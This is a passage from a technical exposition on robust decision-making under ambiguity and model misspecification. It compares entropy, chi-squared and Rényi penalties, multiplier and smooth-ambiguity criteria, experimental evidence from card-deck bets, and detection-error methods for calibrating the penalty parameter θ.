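| Wasserstein | 0.100 × d | 0.009 × d | 0.010 × d |

Whether the catastrophe or the coin involves the larger shift depends on the distance used. Under chi-squared, the catastrophe is twice as far away as the coin, because chi-squared grows with the square of the likelihood ratio, while relative entropy depends on its logarithm. At θ = 100, an agent with a chi-squared penalty would give up 6 units to avoid the one-in-a-thousand loss of 1,000, while an agent with a relative entropy penalty would give up 314. For a loss of 100, the amounts are nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.17.

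The infinite entries arise because Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues require φ(t)/t to grow without limit, which makes the penalty for shifting probability to a state with almost no baseline probability extremely large. The reverse entropy and total variation fail this condition, so they allow new states at a finite penalty. That penalty may be too small. At θ = 100, the reverse entropy penalty is about 1 unit for giving the explosion a probability of 0.01, which lowers plan A's expected utility by about 101. The penalty would be the same for any other disaster someone could name, so the agent would have to decide in advance which disasters to list.

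Wasserstein distance can separate small departures from the baseline from large ones, even when relative entropy is infinite for both. Suppose the baseline for a bridge includes only loads of up to 30 tonnes. Moving a probability of 0.01 from 30 tonnes to 31 gives a distance of 0.01, and moving it to 130 tonnes gives a distance of 1. This suits measurement errors and situations slightly outside past experience, which is one reason the method is popular for decisions based on data samples. It is less helpful for the process that works, fails or explodes, because someone has to decide how far an explosion is from an ordinary failure, and the result depends mostly on that decision.

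### Additivity over independent parts

A common defence of relative entropy is that it adds up over unrelated parts of a problem. If q₁ and q₂ describe two independent processes, and the alternatives p₁ and p₂ are also independent, then

R(p₁ × p₂ || q₁ × q₂) = R(p₁||q₁) + R(p₂||q₂).

The entropy penalty for moving a hundred independent coins from a 0.5 to a 0.6 probability of heads is 2.0 nats, a hundred times the penalty for moving one. The chi-squared distance for the same move is 24.8, although the separate distances also sum to 2.0. Under the chi-squared distance, how implausible a bias in each coin counts as therefore depends on the number of unrelated coins.

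McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, turn this property into an argument for relative entropy. Generalised Bayes updates a baseline distribution over actions or parameters using a chosen loss L instead of a likelihood. The new weights are proportional to the baseline weights times exp(−ηL), where η controls how strongly the losses count. The multiplier criterion uses the same kind of exponential tilt, but there the imagined opponent chooses the distribution to increase the agent's losses, whereas here the agent chooses it to reduce them. The new weights minimise expected loss plus 1/η times relative entropy from the baseline.

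McAlinn and Takanashi ask when that penalty is the right one. Their main requirement applies to problems with two independent halves, where the baseline is a product distribution and the losses add. The best distribution must also be a product, and the ranking of product distributions must depend only on how their halves rank. They show that this requirement makes the penalty additive, and state that relative entropy is the only additive f-divergence, up to scale.

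That last statement is too strong, because the reverse entropy R(q||p) is also additive. It corresponds to φ(t) = −ln t, which meets all the conditions on φ. The requirement that the best distribution be a product rules it out. With a reverse penalty, the best weights are proportional to the baseline weights divided by the sum of the loss and a constant, and a sum of two losses in a denominator does not split into two factors. So the argument for relative entropy needs this product requirement as well as additivity.

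*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows how much additivity leaves open. It drops the restriction to f-divergences and asks for two properties. The distance must be additive, and it must never increase when someone discards information, for example by recording only whether a process failed and not how. Every such distance that is finite when the likelihood ratios are bounded is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences, taken in either direction. The Rényi divergence of order t is

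R_t(p||q) = ln( Σ p(s)^t q(s)^(1−t) ) / (t − 1),

and it approaches relative entropy as t approaches 1. At order 2, the catastrophe lies 0.078 from the baseline and the coin 0.039, the opposite of their ranking under relative entropy. At order ½, giving a new state a probability of 0.01 costs only 0.010. Additivity therefore doesn't settle whether the catastrophe is the larger shift, or whether an agent may fear a state with zero baseline probability. The variational criterion also requires a convex cost, which excludes some of the higher orders, but order ½ and the reverse entropy both pass.

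An agent also probably doesn't need an additive distance to keep unrelated decisions separate. Take two independent projects, each with the payoffs of plan A. Under a chi-squared penalty with θ = 100, each is worth 85.5 and the pair is worth 171, so the values add even though the distance doesn't. The projects are not independent in the worst case, where each fails with probability 0.19 and both fail with probability 0.028, less than the 0.036 that independence would imply. An agent who only wants to choose between projects may not care about this dependence.

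In other problems, independence itself is in doubt, as it is for the engineer who fears the hot day. McAlinn and Takanashi say that the case for relative entropy fails without a credible division into independent parts, and they give dependent time series and networks as examples. The sure-thing principle gives a firmer argument, since Strzalecki showed that among variational criteria, only those with an entropy penalty satisfy it. But that result depends on which uncertainties the modeller treats as states, and it doesn't show that nats measure plausibility.

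### Sims's objections

In 2001, when economists had begun to apply these methods to monetary policy, Sims objected in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* to both the methods themselves and the way people were using them. Sims saw no reason to recommend that policymakers violate the sure-thing principle. Someone who applies maxmin separately to each of a series of choices may make choices that don't fit any single set of beliefs, and may accept a group of bets that together are certain to lose money.

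In the running example, a maxmin agent values plan A at 75 and the insurance contract at 5, but owning both guarantees her 100. If she values each one in isolation, a trader can buy the plan for 76 and the contract for 6, paying 82 in total. She refuses either sale if she looks at everything she owns, because selling just one would leave her with 81 at worst, less than the 100 she is sure of now.

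A multiplier agent obeys the sure-thing principle, but at θ = 100 she also accepts a sure loss. She values the two bets at 84.1 and 6.5, and would sell them separately for 85 and 7. An ordinary risk-averse agent who never doubts her baseline would do the same. The loss comes from considering each bet alone, so it is not peculiar to worst-case reasoning. Sims's point about the sure-thing principle still counts against maxmin and the constraint criterion, though Nehring's defence of context-dependent choice is one possible reply.

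Sims would keep minimax as a shortcut for constructing a prior, which the policymaker would compare with their own beliefs and reject if it made no sense. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, carried out a check of this kind on the policy with the best worst case across four models used at the European Central Bank. Its average performance was only moderately worse than the best achievable average. But the prior that would justify it strongly favoured one of the four models, and a central banker who finds that prior absurd has a reason to reconsider the policy.

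The objection to practice is more damaging to the use of distance from a baseline. Sims complained that applications concentrate on a "narrow, technically convenient, uncontroversial range of deviations" from a central model. Sims thought the important unknowns in monetary policy were whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether deflation could escape the central bank's control. The models in the applications he criticised were linear approximations around a steady state. They left out the lower limit on interest rates and treated output above its normal level as just as bad as output below it. An entropy penalty around such a model changes the probabilities of the shocks, but it cannot correct the objective or add a state that the model omits.

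Sims also gives a small calculation that shows how the form of a model can hide its main uncertainty. An agent wants ax to be close to a target y and minimises the expected squared miss. If a has mean ā and variance σ², the best choice is

x = āy / (ā² + σ²).

Suppose a has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the target is usually 10 but is now 11. The agent would choose 11 if a were certain, but the best choice under this uncertainty is 8.8. If the model describes only deviations from a normal level of 10, and the agent applies the uncertainty only to those deviations, the deviation falls from 1 to 0.8 and the agent chooses 10.8. The correction is then 0.2 instead of 2.2, so even a careful worst-case calculation around the second version could miss most of the problem.

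### Confidence in place of distance

An agent can treat plausibility as a matter of degree without measuring it by distance from a baseline. In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) let her judge how reliable her information makes each distribution. She sets aside those that are not reliable enough, then chooses the act with the highest minimum expected utility over the rest. The engineer with a reason to fear the hot day can assign the probability 0.35 whatever reliability she thinks it deserves.

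In Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, confidence also affects how much the surviving distributions count. Each distribution p has a confidence φ(p) between 0 and 1, and an act is worth

min { E_p[f] / φ(p) }, over all p with confidence of at least α₀.

Utility is zero at the worst possible outcome. Dividing by a low confidence raises a distribution's score proportionally, which makes it less likely to be the minimum. The entropy penalty has the same effect, but it adds a fixed amount to the score.

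*On the Confidence Preferences Model* (Chateauneuf and Faro, 2011) applies this to relative entropy by setting φ(p) = exp(−R(p||q)). With a threshold of α₀ = ½, the agent considers every distribution within 0.693 nats of the baseline. Plan A's expected utility divided by confidence is lowest at a failure probability of 0.33, where expected utility is 66.9 and confidence is 0.82. A is therefore worth 81.5 and beats plan B. A constraint agent with the same limit gives full weight to a failure probability of 0.58 and values A at 42.

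The proportional discount avoids the problem with large losses. If losing 1,000 is the worst that can happen, this agent gives up 1.7 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of it, compared with 314 under the fixed charge. However, the rule is sensitive to how far payoffs lie above the worst possible outcome. If every payoff rises by 1,000 while the worst possible outcome stays at zero, plan A is worth 1,089.6, almost its full baseline value of 1,090. The agent's doubt nearly disappears, even though she has learned nothing about the process.

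Hill lets the stakes determine how much confidence the agent needs. A regional governor approves a factory because experts put the chance that its fumes will reach nearby farmland at no more than one in 100,000. Experts give the same estimate for pollen from a proposed genetically modified crop, but the possible gains and losses are a thousand times larger. The governor hesitates to approve the crop because these stakes require more confidence in the estimate than the governor has.

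Hill represents the governor's beliefs by a nested family of sets of distributions. The larger the set, the more confident he is in any claim that is true under every distribution in it. A function called the cautiousness coefficient assigns a set to each level of stakes, and the governor applies maxmin to that set. In Hill's main version, the stakes of an act are its worst possible result.

Suppose the governor is offered bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of a million balls. He knows that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most 10 are. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. He relies on his advisers' estimate and values this bet at $9,989.90. A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. For this bet he relies only on what he knows for certain, that the chance of red is at most 1%, and values it at −$100,000. Maxmin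 with one fixed set of probabilities cannot produce both valuations, because the large bet's payoffs are a thousand times the small bet's, so its value would also have to be a thousand times as large.

The multiplier criterion can lead the governor to accept the small bet and reject the large one, for example with a baseline chance of red of one in 100,000 and θ = $100 million. The reasoning is odd, though, because his worst-case chance of red for the large bet is then about 20%, although he knows the chance is no more than 1%. Hill's largest set contains only probabilities consistent with what the governor knows.

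Hill's model also requires less detailed judgments from the agent. She has to order distributions by confidence, but she doesn't have to say how much more confidence one deserves than another, as she would with an entropy penalty or a confidence function. She does have to decide how quickly the sets should grow with the stakes. If she measures the stakes by the worst result, a single disastrous outcome makes her use the widest set, even when everyone agrees that the outcome is extremely unlikely. Hill presents this measure as one option among several. The results from Rotterdam pose a problem for the rule as a description of behaviour, since only 10 of 70 participants became more averse to ambiguity as their bets grew in proportion.

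### Choosing between a limit and a penalty

A hard set is the better choice when the agent knows something that bounds the probabilities, such as the contents of an urn, a physical constraint or a tested safety margin, because the set's boundary is then not arbitrary. It is also safer when losses are very large compared with θ. Under a fixed penalty per nat, the opponent can make any disaster with positive baseline probability nearly certain if the loss is large enough. A hard set can also include a specific feared error, such as the hot day, at full weight however far it lies from the baseline.

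The penalty makes more sense when no such bound exists, the baseline has a good record, and the likely errors are small and have no known direction. A set would then need a boundary that nobody could justify, while the penalty counts moderate errors and gives extreme ones less weight. Its additivity is also convenient if the problem divides into independent parts. Under either rule, the agent has to add by hand any states that the baseline excludes.

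The variational criterion can also combine a penalty with a hard limit, by making the penalty infinite beyond the limit. If the governor caps the chance of red at 1% and sets θ at $1 million, he values the small bet at about $9,980 and the large one at about −$41,000, so he accepts the small bet and rejects the large one, as under Hill's rule. But his choice still depends on θ. If he set θ at $100 million, he would value the large bet at $5.8 million and accept it, because the penalty makes a 1% chance of red count for less, even though nothing he knows rules that chance out.

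## Several models, none of them fully trusted

The baseline of 0.1 may itself be a compromise. Suppose an optimistic engineer has a model in which the process fails with probability 0.05, a pessimistic engineer has one in which it fails with probability 0.15, and nobody can tell which is right. Plan A has an expected utility of 95 under the optimistic model and 85 under the pessimistic one. Both are higher than the sure 80 from plan B, so a maxmin agent whose set contains only these two models picks A. Her set accounts for the engineers' disagreement but not for the possibility that both are wrong.

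### Distance from the nearest model

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues offer a criterion that allows for both. The agent begins with a set Q of structured models, which are the distributions she has substantive reasons to consider. In *Decision-making under model misspecification*, which applies the approach to climate policy, these reasons include scientific evidence, theory and expert advice. All other distributions are unstructured. Nobody proposes them as descriptions of the process, and the agent uses them only to check how a plan would do if every model in Q were wrong. An unstructured distribution counts for less the further it lies from the nearest structured model:

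The value of f is V(f) = min_p { E_p[f] + min_{q ∈ Q} c(p, q) }, where p ranges over all distributions.

Here c(p, q) is a statistical distance that is zero only when p equals q. With the entropy penalty, c(p, q) = θR(p||q). A failure probability of 0.3 is 0.324 nats from the optimistic model and 0.072 nats from the pessimistic one. At θ = 100, its penalty is 7.2, calculated from the closer, pessimistic model.

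Both steps are minimisations, so their order makes no difference. We can fix a model q, find the worst p for it, and then look for the q that gives the lowest result. The search over p gives the multiplier value from before, so the criterion becomes

V(f) = min over q in Q of { −θ ln E_q[exp(−f/θ)] }.

| Model | Expected utility of A | Worst-case failure probability, θ = 100 | Value of A with the penalty |
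|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, 0.05 | 95 | 0.13 | 91.8 |
| Pessimistic, 0.15 | 85 | 0.32 | 77.1 |

Plan A is therefore worth 77.1, and the agent picks B even though A is better under both engineers' models. This criterion reduces to the ordinary multiplier criterion when Q contains only one model, and to maxmin over Q when θ is infinite.

Adding the average of the two models, 0.1, to the set changes nothing under the entropy penalty. For the average model, E_q[exp(−f/θ)] is the average of the engineers' two figures, so it can't be higher than both. With some other distances, an average can give a lower value than either original model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues have a separate axiom for agents who dislike such hybrids, on the grounds that a mixture of two models is never better motivated than the models themselves.

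### From doubted models to a choice

The axioms use the two rankings of Gilboa and colleagues, one for preferences the agent can defend to others and one for all her choices. The defensible ranking now includes doubt about each model. Under the entropy penalty, f ranks at least as high as g only if f's multiplier value is at least as high as g's for every q in Q. Plan A is worth 91.8 under the optimistic model and 77.1 under the pessimistic one, so this ranking doesn't order A and a sure 80. Consistency and Caution then determine the choice, as they did for maxmin. The agent can't defend A as being at least as good as a sure 80, so she takes the 80.

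Two coherence axioms connect the rankings to Q. One makes her ignore any state to which every structured model gives probability zero. The other determines which distributions she must consider without a penalty. If p is a structured model or an average of structured models, she must prefer any sure outcome worth more than E_p[f] to the plan f. For every other p, this must fail for some plan. The pessimistic model gives A an expected utility of 85, so she must prefer a sure 86 to A, and she does, since she values A at 77.1. At a failure probability of 0.3, A's expected utility is 70, but she doesn't prefer a sure 71 to A. No structured model or average of structured models gives a failure probability of 0.3, so that distribution can lower her valuation only with a penalty added to its expected utility.

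The remaining axioms are a technical continuity condition and two that compare different sets of models. A preference that is defensible under Q must remain defensible when a model is removed from Q, and a preference that is defensible under each model alone must be defensible under the whole set. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that these axioms, with weak certainty independence for the defensible ranking, hold exactly when the agent uses their criterion with the same distance c for every Q. The distance is unique once the utility scale is fixed. Unlike the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, Q is given as part of the problem, like the list of plans. If a third engineer proposes another model, the agent adds it to Q and changes nothing else.

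### An agent who fears only ambiguity

Suppose the agent satisfies full certainty independence instead of the weak form. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that she then uses plain maxmin over Q:

V(f) = min over q in Q of E_q[f].

A finite positive penalty would let her ranking change with the stakes, as it does under the multiplier criterion. Full certainty independence rules this out, so each distribution's penalty must be either zero or infinite. The coherence axiom allows a zero penalty only for the structured models and their averages, so all other distributions have an infinite penalty and do not affect her ranking.

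Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this agent misspecification neutral. They reach the same result by defining a neutral agent as one who chooses f over g whenever every structured model gives f at least as high an expected utility. The agent with θ = 100 is not neutral, since she picks B even though every structured model gives it the lower expected utility. Her distrust is fairly mild, though. If two bets have the same prizes and every structured model gives the first at least as high a chance of winning, she is willing to choose the first. This holds for relative entropy and for the other f-divergences in their theory.

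The theorem allows for a maxmin agent who fears misspecification, because she can put more into her set than the engineers' models. If she includes every failure probability within 0.02 nats of either model, her range extends up to about 0.226. Plan A is then worth 77.4, and she picks B at any scale. She satisfies certainty independence and has protected herself against errors in both engineers' models, but she violates the coherence axiom because she gives full weight to probabilities that nobody proposed.

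So an agent has to give up certainty independence, the special standing of her structured models, or her fear that they are all wrong. Giving up the special standing is a small loss if the line between structured and unstructured models is vague, and a larger one if Q consists of two carefully tested models and the others are there only to fill out the set. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) treats ambiguity and misspecification as attitudes the agent takes towards her list of models. She is willing to commit to the list being adequate in the limit under ambiguity, but not under misspecification.

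### Weights in place of the minimum

Caution makes the pessimistic engineer decisive, even if nearly all the evidence supports the optimistic one. An agent who drops Caution but keeps Consistency can combine the models' values in many other ways. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed one in 2005, known as smooth ambiguity. The agent gives each model q a weight μ(q), with the weights summing to one, and scores a plan by

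V(f) = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(q) φ(E_q[f]) ), summed over all q in Q,

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, she is a Bayesian who averages the models. If φ is concave, she dislikes it when the models disagree about a plan's expected utility. The weights describe how likely she thinks each model is, and φ describes how much the uncertainty bothers her. Maxmin puts both into a single set.

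When φ(x) = −exp(−x/ξ), this is another entropy penalty. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, derive it from an opponent who leaves each model alone and changes the weights from μ to ν:

V(f) = min over ν of { Σ ν(q) E_q[f] + ξR(ν||μ) }.

If the two engineers have equal weights and ξ = 5, the opponent raises the pessimistic engineer's weight from 0.5 to 0.88, and plan A is worth 87.8 instead of the Bayesian 90. The earlier treatment of Ellsberg's three-colour urn applied this criterion, with the urn's possible contents as the states.

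Hansen and Sargent conclude that if the states in Anscombe and Aumann's framework are the parameters of statistical models, then Strzalecki's axioms, and those of Maccheroni and colleagues, describe doubt about the weights on models. But a different doubt motivated Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion in 2001, namely that a given model might be wrong. The framework can represent that doubt only if the agent can also distrust the lotteries, whose odds the usual axioms treat as known.

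Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, point out that smooth ambiguity also depends on the agent using expected utility for known risks. Banking rules use expected shortfall, the average loss over some fraction of the worst cases. Suppose a firm loses 100 if the process fails and looks at the worst 10% of cases. If the failure probability is 0.1, all of those cases are failures, so the shortfall is 100. Under the engineers' models, the shortfalls are 50 and 100, which average 75. The firm would look safer because its engineers disagree, even though the average failure probability is still 0.1. Van Oosten and Wang instead build a set of averaged models from the weights, make it larger for more ambiguity-averse agents, and take the worst shortfall over that set. They use a separate entropy adjustment for possible misspecification.

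### Two penalties

An agent can doubt both the models and the weights. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues give a criterion with a penalty for each:

V(f) = −ξ ln Σ μ(q) exp(−v_q(f)/ξ), where v_q(f) = −θ ln E_q[exp(−f/θ)].

A low θ means strong doubt about each model, and a low ξ means strong doubt about the weights. The table shows the value of plan A when the engineers have equal weights.

| | ξ infinite | ξ = 100 | ξ = 5 | ξ near zero |
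|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ infinite | 90.0 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| θ = 100 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 77.1 |

Three of the corners are criteria already introduced. The Bayesian average gives 90.0, maxmin over the two models gives 85.0, and the cautious criterion at θ = 100 gives 77.1. The fourth corner, 84.4, is the plain average of the two multiplier values. Doubt about the weights alone never makes the agent switch to B, because both engineers' models favour A. At θ = 100, she switches to B when ξ falls below about 4.5.

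If the agent thinks every model is wrong, the weight μ(q) can no longer be the probability that q is true. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability that q is the best approximation in the set. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.3. After many runs, a Bayesian who considers only the two engineers' models puts nearly all the weight on 0.15, the nearer one. She values A at 85, although its true expected utility is 70. Experience with a fixed list of models removes the ambiguity about the weights, so ξ no longer matters, but it does not remove the misspecification. With θ = 100 she still values A at 77.1 and picks B.

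Hansen and Miao found that if the penalties stay fixed, doubt about the weights disappears from an agent's decisions as she evaluates her plan over shorter periods, while doubt about the models does not. Suppose a plan's utility over a year has variance σ² within each model, and two equally weighted models put its mean one unit above and one unit below their average. If both penalties are large, doubt about the models lowers the plan's value by about σ²/(2θ), and doubt about the weights lowers it by about 1/(2ξ). Suppose the agent instead evaluates each month separately, leaving aside what she learns along the way. The monthly variance within each model is σ²/12, so the twelve reductions from doubt about the models still add up to σ²/(2θ). But the models' monthly means are each 1/12 from their average, so the variance of the means is 1/144, and the twelve reductions from doubt about the weights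 add up to only 1/(24ξ). Hansen and Miao keep this doubt from disappearing by shrinking ξ in proportion to the length of the period, so a ξ estimated from yearly decisions has to be rescaled for monthly ones.

### When two penalties reduce to one

In 2007, Hansen and Sargent used two entropy penalties, each with its own operator, for an agent who must estimate a hidden state of the economy while doubting her model of it. One operator adjusted for errors in the model given the hidden state, and the other for errors in the probabilities she assigned to that state. They noticed that a single operator could replace both when the penalties were equal. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves that this is the only case in which it can.

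The proof starts from the chain rule for relative entropy. Imagine that the opponent chooses a joint distribution P over models and states, by choosing weights ν(q) and then a distribution p_q to replace each model. The agent's own joint distribution P̄ has weights μ(q) and leaves the models as they are. The log-likelihood ratio splits into two parts:

ln( ν(q)p_q(s) / μ(q)q(s) ) = ln( ν(q)/μ(q) ) + ln( p_q(s)/q(s) ).

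Averaging both sides under P gives

R(P||P̄) = R(ν||μ) + Σ ν(q) R(p_q||q).

The two-penalty criterion multiplies the first term on the right by ξ and the second by θ. If ξ = θ, the total is θR(P||P̄), a single entropy penalty on the joint distribution. The models then disappear from the formula, because exp(−v_q(f)/θ) is just E_q[exp(−f/θ)]:

V(f) = −θ ln Σ μ(q) E_q[exp(−f/θ)] = −θ ln E_q̄[exp(−f/θ)],

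where q̄ is the weighted average of the models. For plan A at θ = 100, the exponential terms are 0.3995 for the optimistic engineer and 0.4627 for the pessimistic one. Their average is 0.4311, which gives 84.1. This is exactly the value that an agent with a baseline of 0.1 reached in the first place.

Conversely, suppose a single entropy penalty with coefficient κ always equals the two-part penalty. It must be zero when the opponent changes nothing, so its baseline must be P̄. The two penalties agree only if κ = ξ when the opponent changes only the weights, and only if κ = θ when he changes only the distributions within the models. So θ must equal ξ, provided the agent gives positive weight to more than one model.

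This leaves open whether an agent with unequal penalties might still value every plan as if she had one penalty and some other baseline. Hashidate rules that out by looking at small stakes. There, such an agent seems to have a single penalty θ′ given by

1/θ′ = (1 − D)/θ + D/ξ,

where D is the share of the plan's variance that comes from the models disagreeing about its mean. This share can differ from plan to plan. In Hashidate's example, an optimistic forecast gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a boom, a normal year and a crash. A pessimistic forecast gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The investor weights them equally and has θ = 1 and ξ = 3. The forecasts agree about a normal year, so for a claim that pays 1 in a normal year, D is zero and the investor behaves as if she had a single penalty of exactly 1. For a claim that pays 1 in a boom, D is about 10%, and the single penalty that reproduces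 her valuation is 1.06. No single penalty fits both.

With only two states, as in the running example, D is the same for every plan. It is 2.8% here, because the engineers' disagreement contributes 25 to plan A's total variance of 900. A single penalty then comes close but isn't exact. At θ = 100 and ξ = 5, the single penalty would have to be about 68 to reproduce the value of plan A and about 70 to reproduce the value of the insurance contract that pays 100 if the process fails.

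Hashidate also shows that the reduction requires φ to be exponential, and that within a family of power divergences that includes chi-squared, only relative entropy allows it. Anyone estimating the penalties from choices can use the variation in D, first finding θ from plans on which the models agree and then ξ from plans on which they disagree.

There is no general reason to expect θ and ξ to be equal. Hashidate describes an investor who has her own forecast and an adviser's. Her θ reflects the fear that either forecast is wrong about the market, while her ξ reflects the fear that she has misjudged how much to rely on each. Economists often assume the two are equal anyway, because they can then replace all the models with their average and choose just one penalty.

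The drawback of equal penalties is that disagreement among models no longer affects the agent. With θ = ξ = 100, plan A is worth 84.1 whether the engineers put the failure probability at 0.05 and 0.15, at 0.01 and 0.19, or both at 0.1. She also loses Ellsberg's preference for known odds. Suppose an undisclosed urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, and a winning bet pays 100. With both penalties at 100, she values a bet on this urn at 38.0, the same as a bet on an urn that is half red and half black under her model. If θ is 200 and ξ is 100, the half-and-half urn is worth 43.8 and the undisclosed one is still worth 38.0. An agent of this kind shows Ellsberg's preference only if she doubts her weights more strongly than her models. Most people in front of a transparent urn meet this condition, since they have no reason to doubt its contents.

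### An experiment with decks of cards

In *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), Aydogan, Berger and colleagues tested whether people treat risk, ambiguity and misspecification differently. They offered 125 students at Bocconi University bets on the colour of a card drawn from a deck. A correct bet paid €20. The students chose which colour to bet on, so they had little reason to suspect that the deck was rigged against them. For each deck, they chose between the bet and a series of sure amounts, which revealed how much the bet was worth to them.

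In the simplest case, half the cards were black. In the others, the experimenters drew the deck from a pile. For compound risk, half of the decks in the pile were 25% black and half were 75% black. For ambiguity, the pile contained only those two types, in unknown proportions. For misspecification, at least half of the pile consisted of those two types, but the rest could have any composition. A second version replaced 25% and 75% with 0% and 100%. The table shows how much less, in euros, the students valued each bet than a bet on the half-black deck.

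| | Decks 0% or 100% black | Decks 25% or 75% black |
|---|---|---|
| Compound risk | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Ambiguity | 1.18 | 1.81 |
| Misspecification | 1.71 | 2.10 |

A bet on a deck the students knew nothing about was worth €2.30 less. Averaged over the two versions, the students gave up €0.84 to face compound risk instead of ambiguity, and another €0.53 to avoid misspecification. These amounts are 8.4% and 5.3% of the bet's expected payoff of €10. Someone who maximised expected utility and treated the colours symmetrically would give up nothing to avoid either.

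Some of the students' caution came from the two-stage draw itself, since they disliked the 25% or 75% decks even when they knew the odds. To check whether confusion explained the results, Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 professionals at an actuarial congress, for prizes of €200, but paid only one participant in ten. On average the actuaries treated compound risk like simple risk, but they still gave up 13.1% of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together, compared with 10.5% among the students. The figure was 11.2% in an online version with 740 people, who each saw only one of the three types of pile and so could not be reacting to the contrast between them.

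The numbers are hard to reconcile with maxmin over the listed decks. If utility is proportional to money, a maxmin agent thinks a bet on the 0% or 100% deck is worth nothing, because the deck may contain no cards of her colour. She would therefore give up €10 to avoid it, and €5 to avoid the 25% or 75% deck. The students gave up less than €2 in both cases. The cautious criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues is at least as pessimistic as maxmin over the same decks, so it fits no better. Smooth ambiguity fits better than either. With ξ at about €45, it matches the €1.11 the students gave up to avoid ambiguity in the 0% or 100% version and predicts €0.28 in the other version, where they gave up €0.50.

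The evidence on misspecification is weaker. In the 25% or 75% version, the extra amount for misspecification was €0.37, significant only at the 10% level. One reason is that the experiment only approximates misspecification. A student can list every possible composition of a deck, which nobody can do for the ways a climate model might be wrong. Aydogan and colleagues accept this limitation and suspect that misspecification matters more outside the laboratory.

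It was €0.50 in the 0% or 100% version, which is harder to explain. Any other deck in the pile gives a better chance of winning than the worse of the two listed decks, so adding unknown decks cannot make the worst case worse. A lower θ cannot explain it either, because an entropy penalty cannot shift probability to a colour that a deck does not contain. If the students had spread their weights over more decks, the chance of winning would have varied less across the models, and smooth ambiguity with the same ξ would predict a smaller reduction. The students may have trusted their weights less once they knew the list was incomplete, which would mean that ξ depends on how complete the list of models is.

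## How much doubt is reasonable: tests of whether models can be told apart

The choice between plans A and B switches at a θ of about 66, but an agent has no obvious way to tell whether her θ should be above or below 66. The value of θ depends on the unit of utility, so it means little outside the problem at hand. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) propose setting θ with a statistical test. The agent tries a value of θ, finds the resulting worst-case distribution, and asks how often someone with the available data would confuse that distribution with the baseline. If the two are easy to tell apart, she is guarding against an error that the data would probably have revealed already, and she should raise θ.

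A likelihood-ratio test between the baseline and worst-case models picks whichever makes the data more likely. It can pick the worst case when the baseline is true, or the reverse. The detection-error probability is the average of the probabilities of these two errors. It is 50% when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become more different or as data accumulate.

The engineer has twenty trials, and at θ = 100 her worst-case failure probability for plan A is 0.23. Since f(s) + θ ln(p*(s)/q(s)) equals V(f) in every state, adding up over n trials gives

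log-likelihood ratio of p* to q = n × (V(f) − average utility in the trials) / θ.

The test therefore picks the worst case exactly when the plan's average payoff in the trials is below V(f). For plan A, V(f) is 84.1, so the test picks the worst case if there are four or more failures in twenty trials. If the true failure probability is 0.1, the test makes this mistake 13% of the time. If it is 0.23, as in the worst case, there are three or fewer failures 28% of the time, and the test wrongly picks 0.1. The detection-error probability is the average of these two error rates, 21%, so it is still reasonable to worry about the worst case after twenty trials.

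### The same θ in different problems

| Payoffs of plan A | Trials | θ | Worst-case failure probability | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 200 or 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.45 | 3% |
| 200 or 0 | 20 | 200 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 100 or 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.23 | 3.5% |
| 100 or 0 | 100 | 200 | 0.15 | 20% |

If the engineer keeps θ at 100 when the payoffs double, she starts to fear a failure probability of 0.45, which she would rarely fail to detect in twenty trials. If she keeps it at 100 after eighty more trials, she ignores most of the information they could provide. In both cases she has to double θ to keep the error probability near 20%. Resetting θ when the stakes change also stops the multiplier agent from growing more cautious as they rise, because it holds the distance of the worst case fixed, as the constraint criterion does.

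The error probability depends on the plan. At θ = 100, the contract that pays 100 if the process fails has a worst-case failure probability of 0.04, and a test based on twenty trials picks wrongly between 0.04 and 0.1 about 29% of the time. Plan B has no worst case to test. The agent therefore has to decide which plan to use to calibrate θ, and the natural candidate is the one she expects to choose.

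Anderson and colleagues make the same point with two economies. In one, consumption growth has a small persistent component, so the effect of a shock builds up over about ten years. A bad shock then does more damage to lifetime utility, so the opponent shifts the probabilities further at any given θ, and the shift can be detected sooner. If 1/θ measured risk aversion, a trait of the person, it should be the same in both economies, but if it measures doubt, it should depend on how easily the models can be told apart using the data.

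### The Gaussian case

In many economic models the shocks ε are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, and utility is linear in them. If a shock of one standard deviation changes utility by λ, the exponential tilt shifts the mean of ε to w = −λ/θ and leaves the variance at 1. The log-likelihood ratio of the worst case to the baseline for one observation is then

wε − w²/2,

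and for T observations it is

L = w Σ ε − w²T/2.

Under the baseline, the sum of the shocks has mean 0 and variance T, so L is normal with mean −w²T/2 and variance w²T. The test wrongly picks the worst case when L is positive, which requires L to be |w|√T/2 standard deviations above its mean. Under the worst case the mean of L is +w²T/2, and the test errs when L is negative, which is equally unlikely. The average of the two is therefore

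detection-error probability = Φ(−|w|√T/2),

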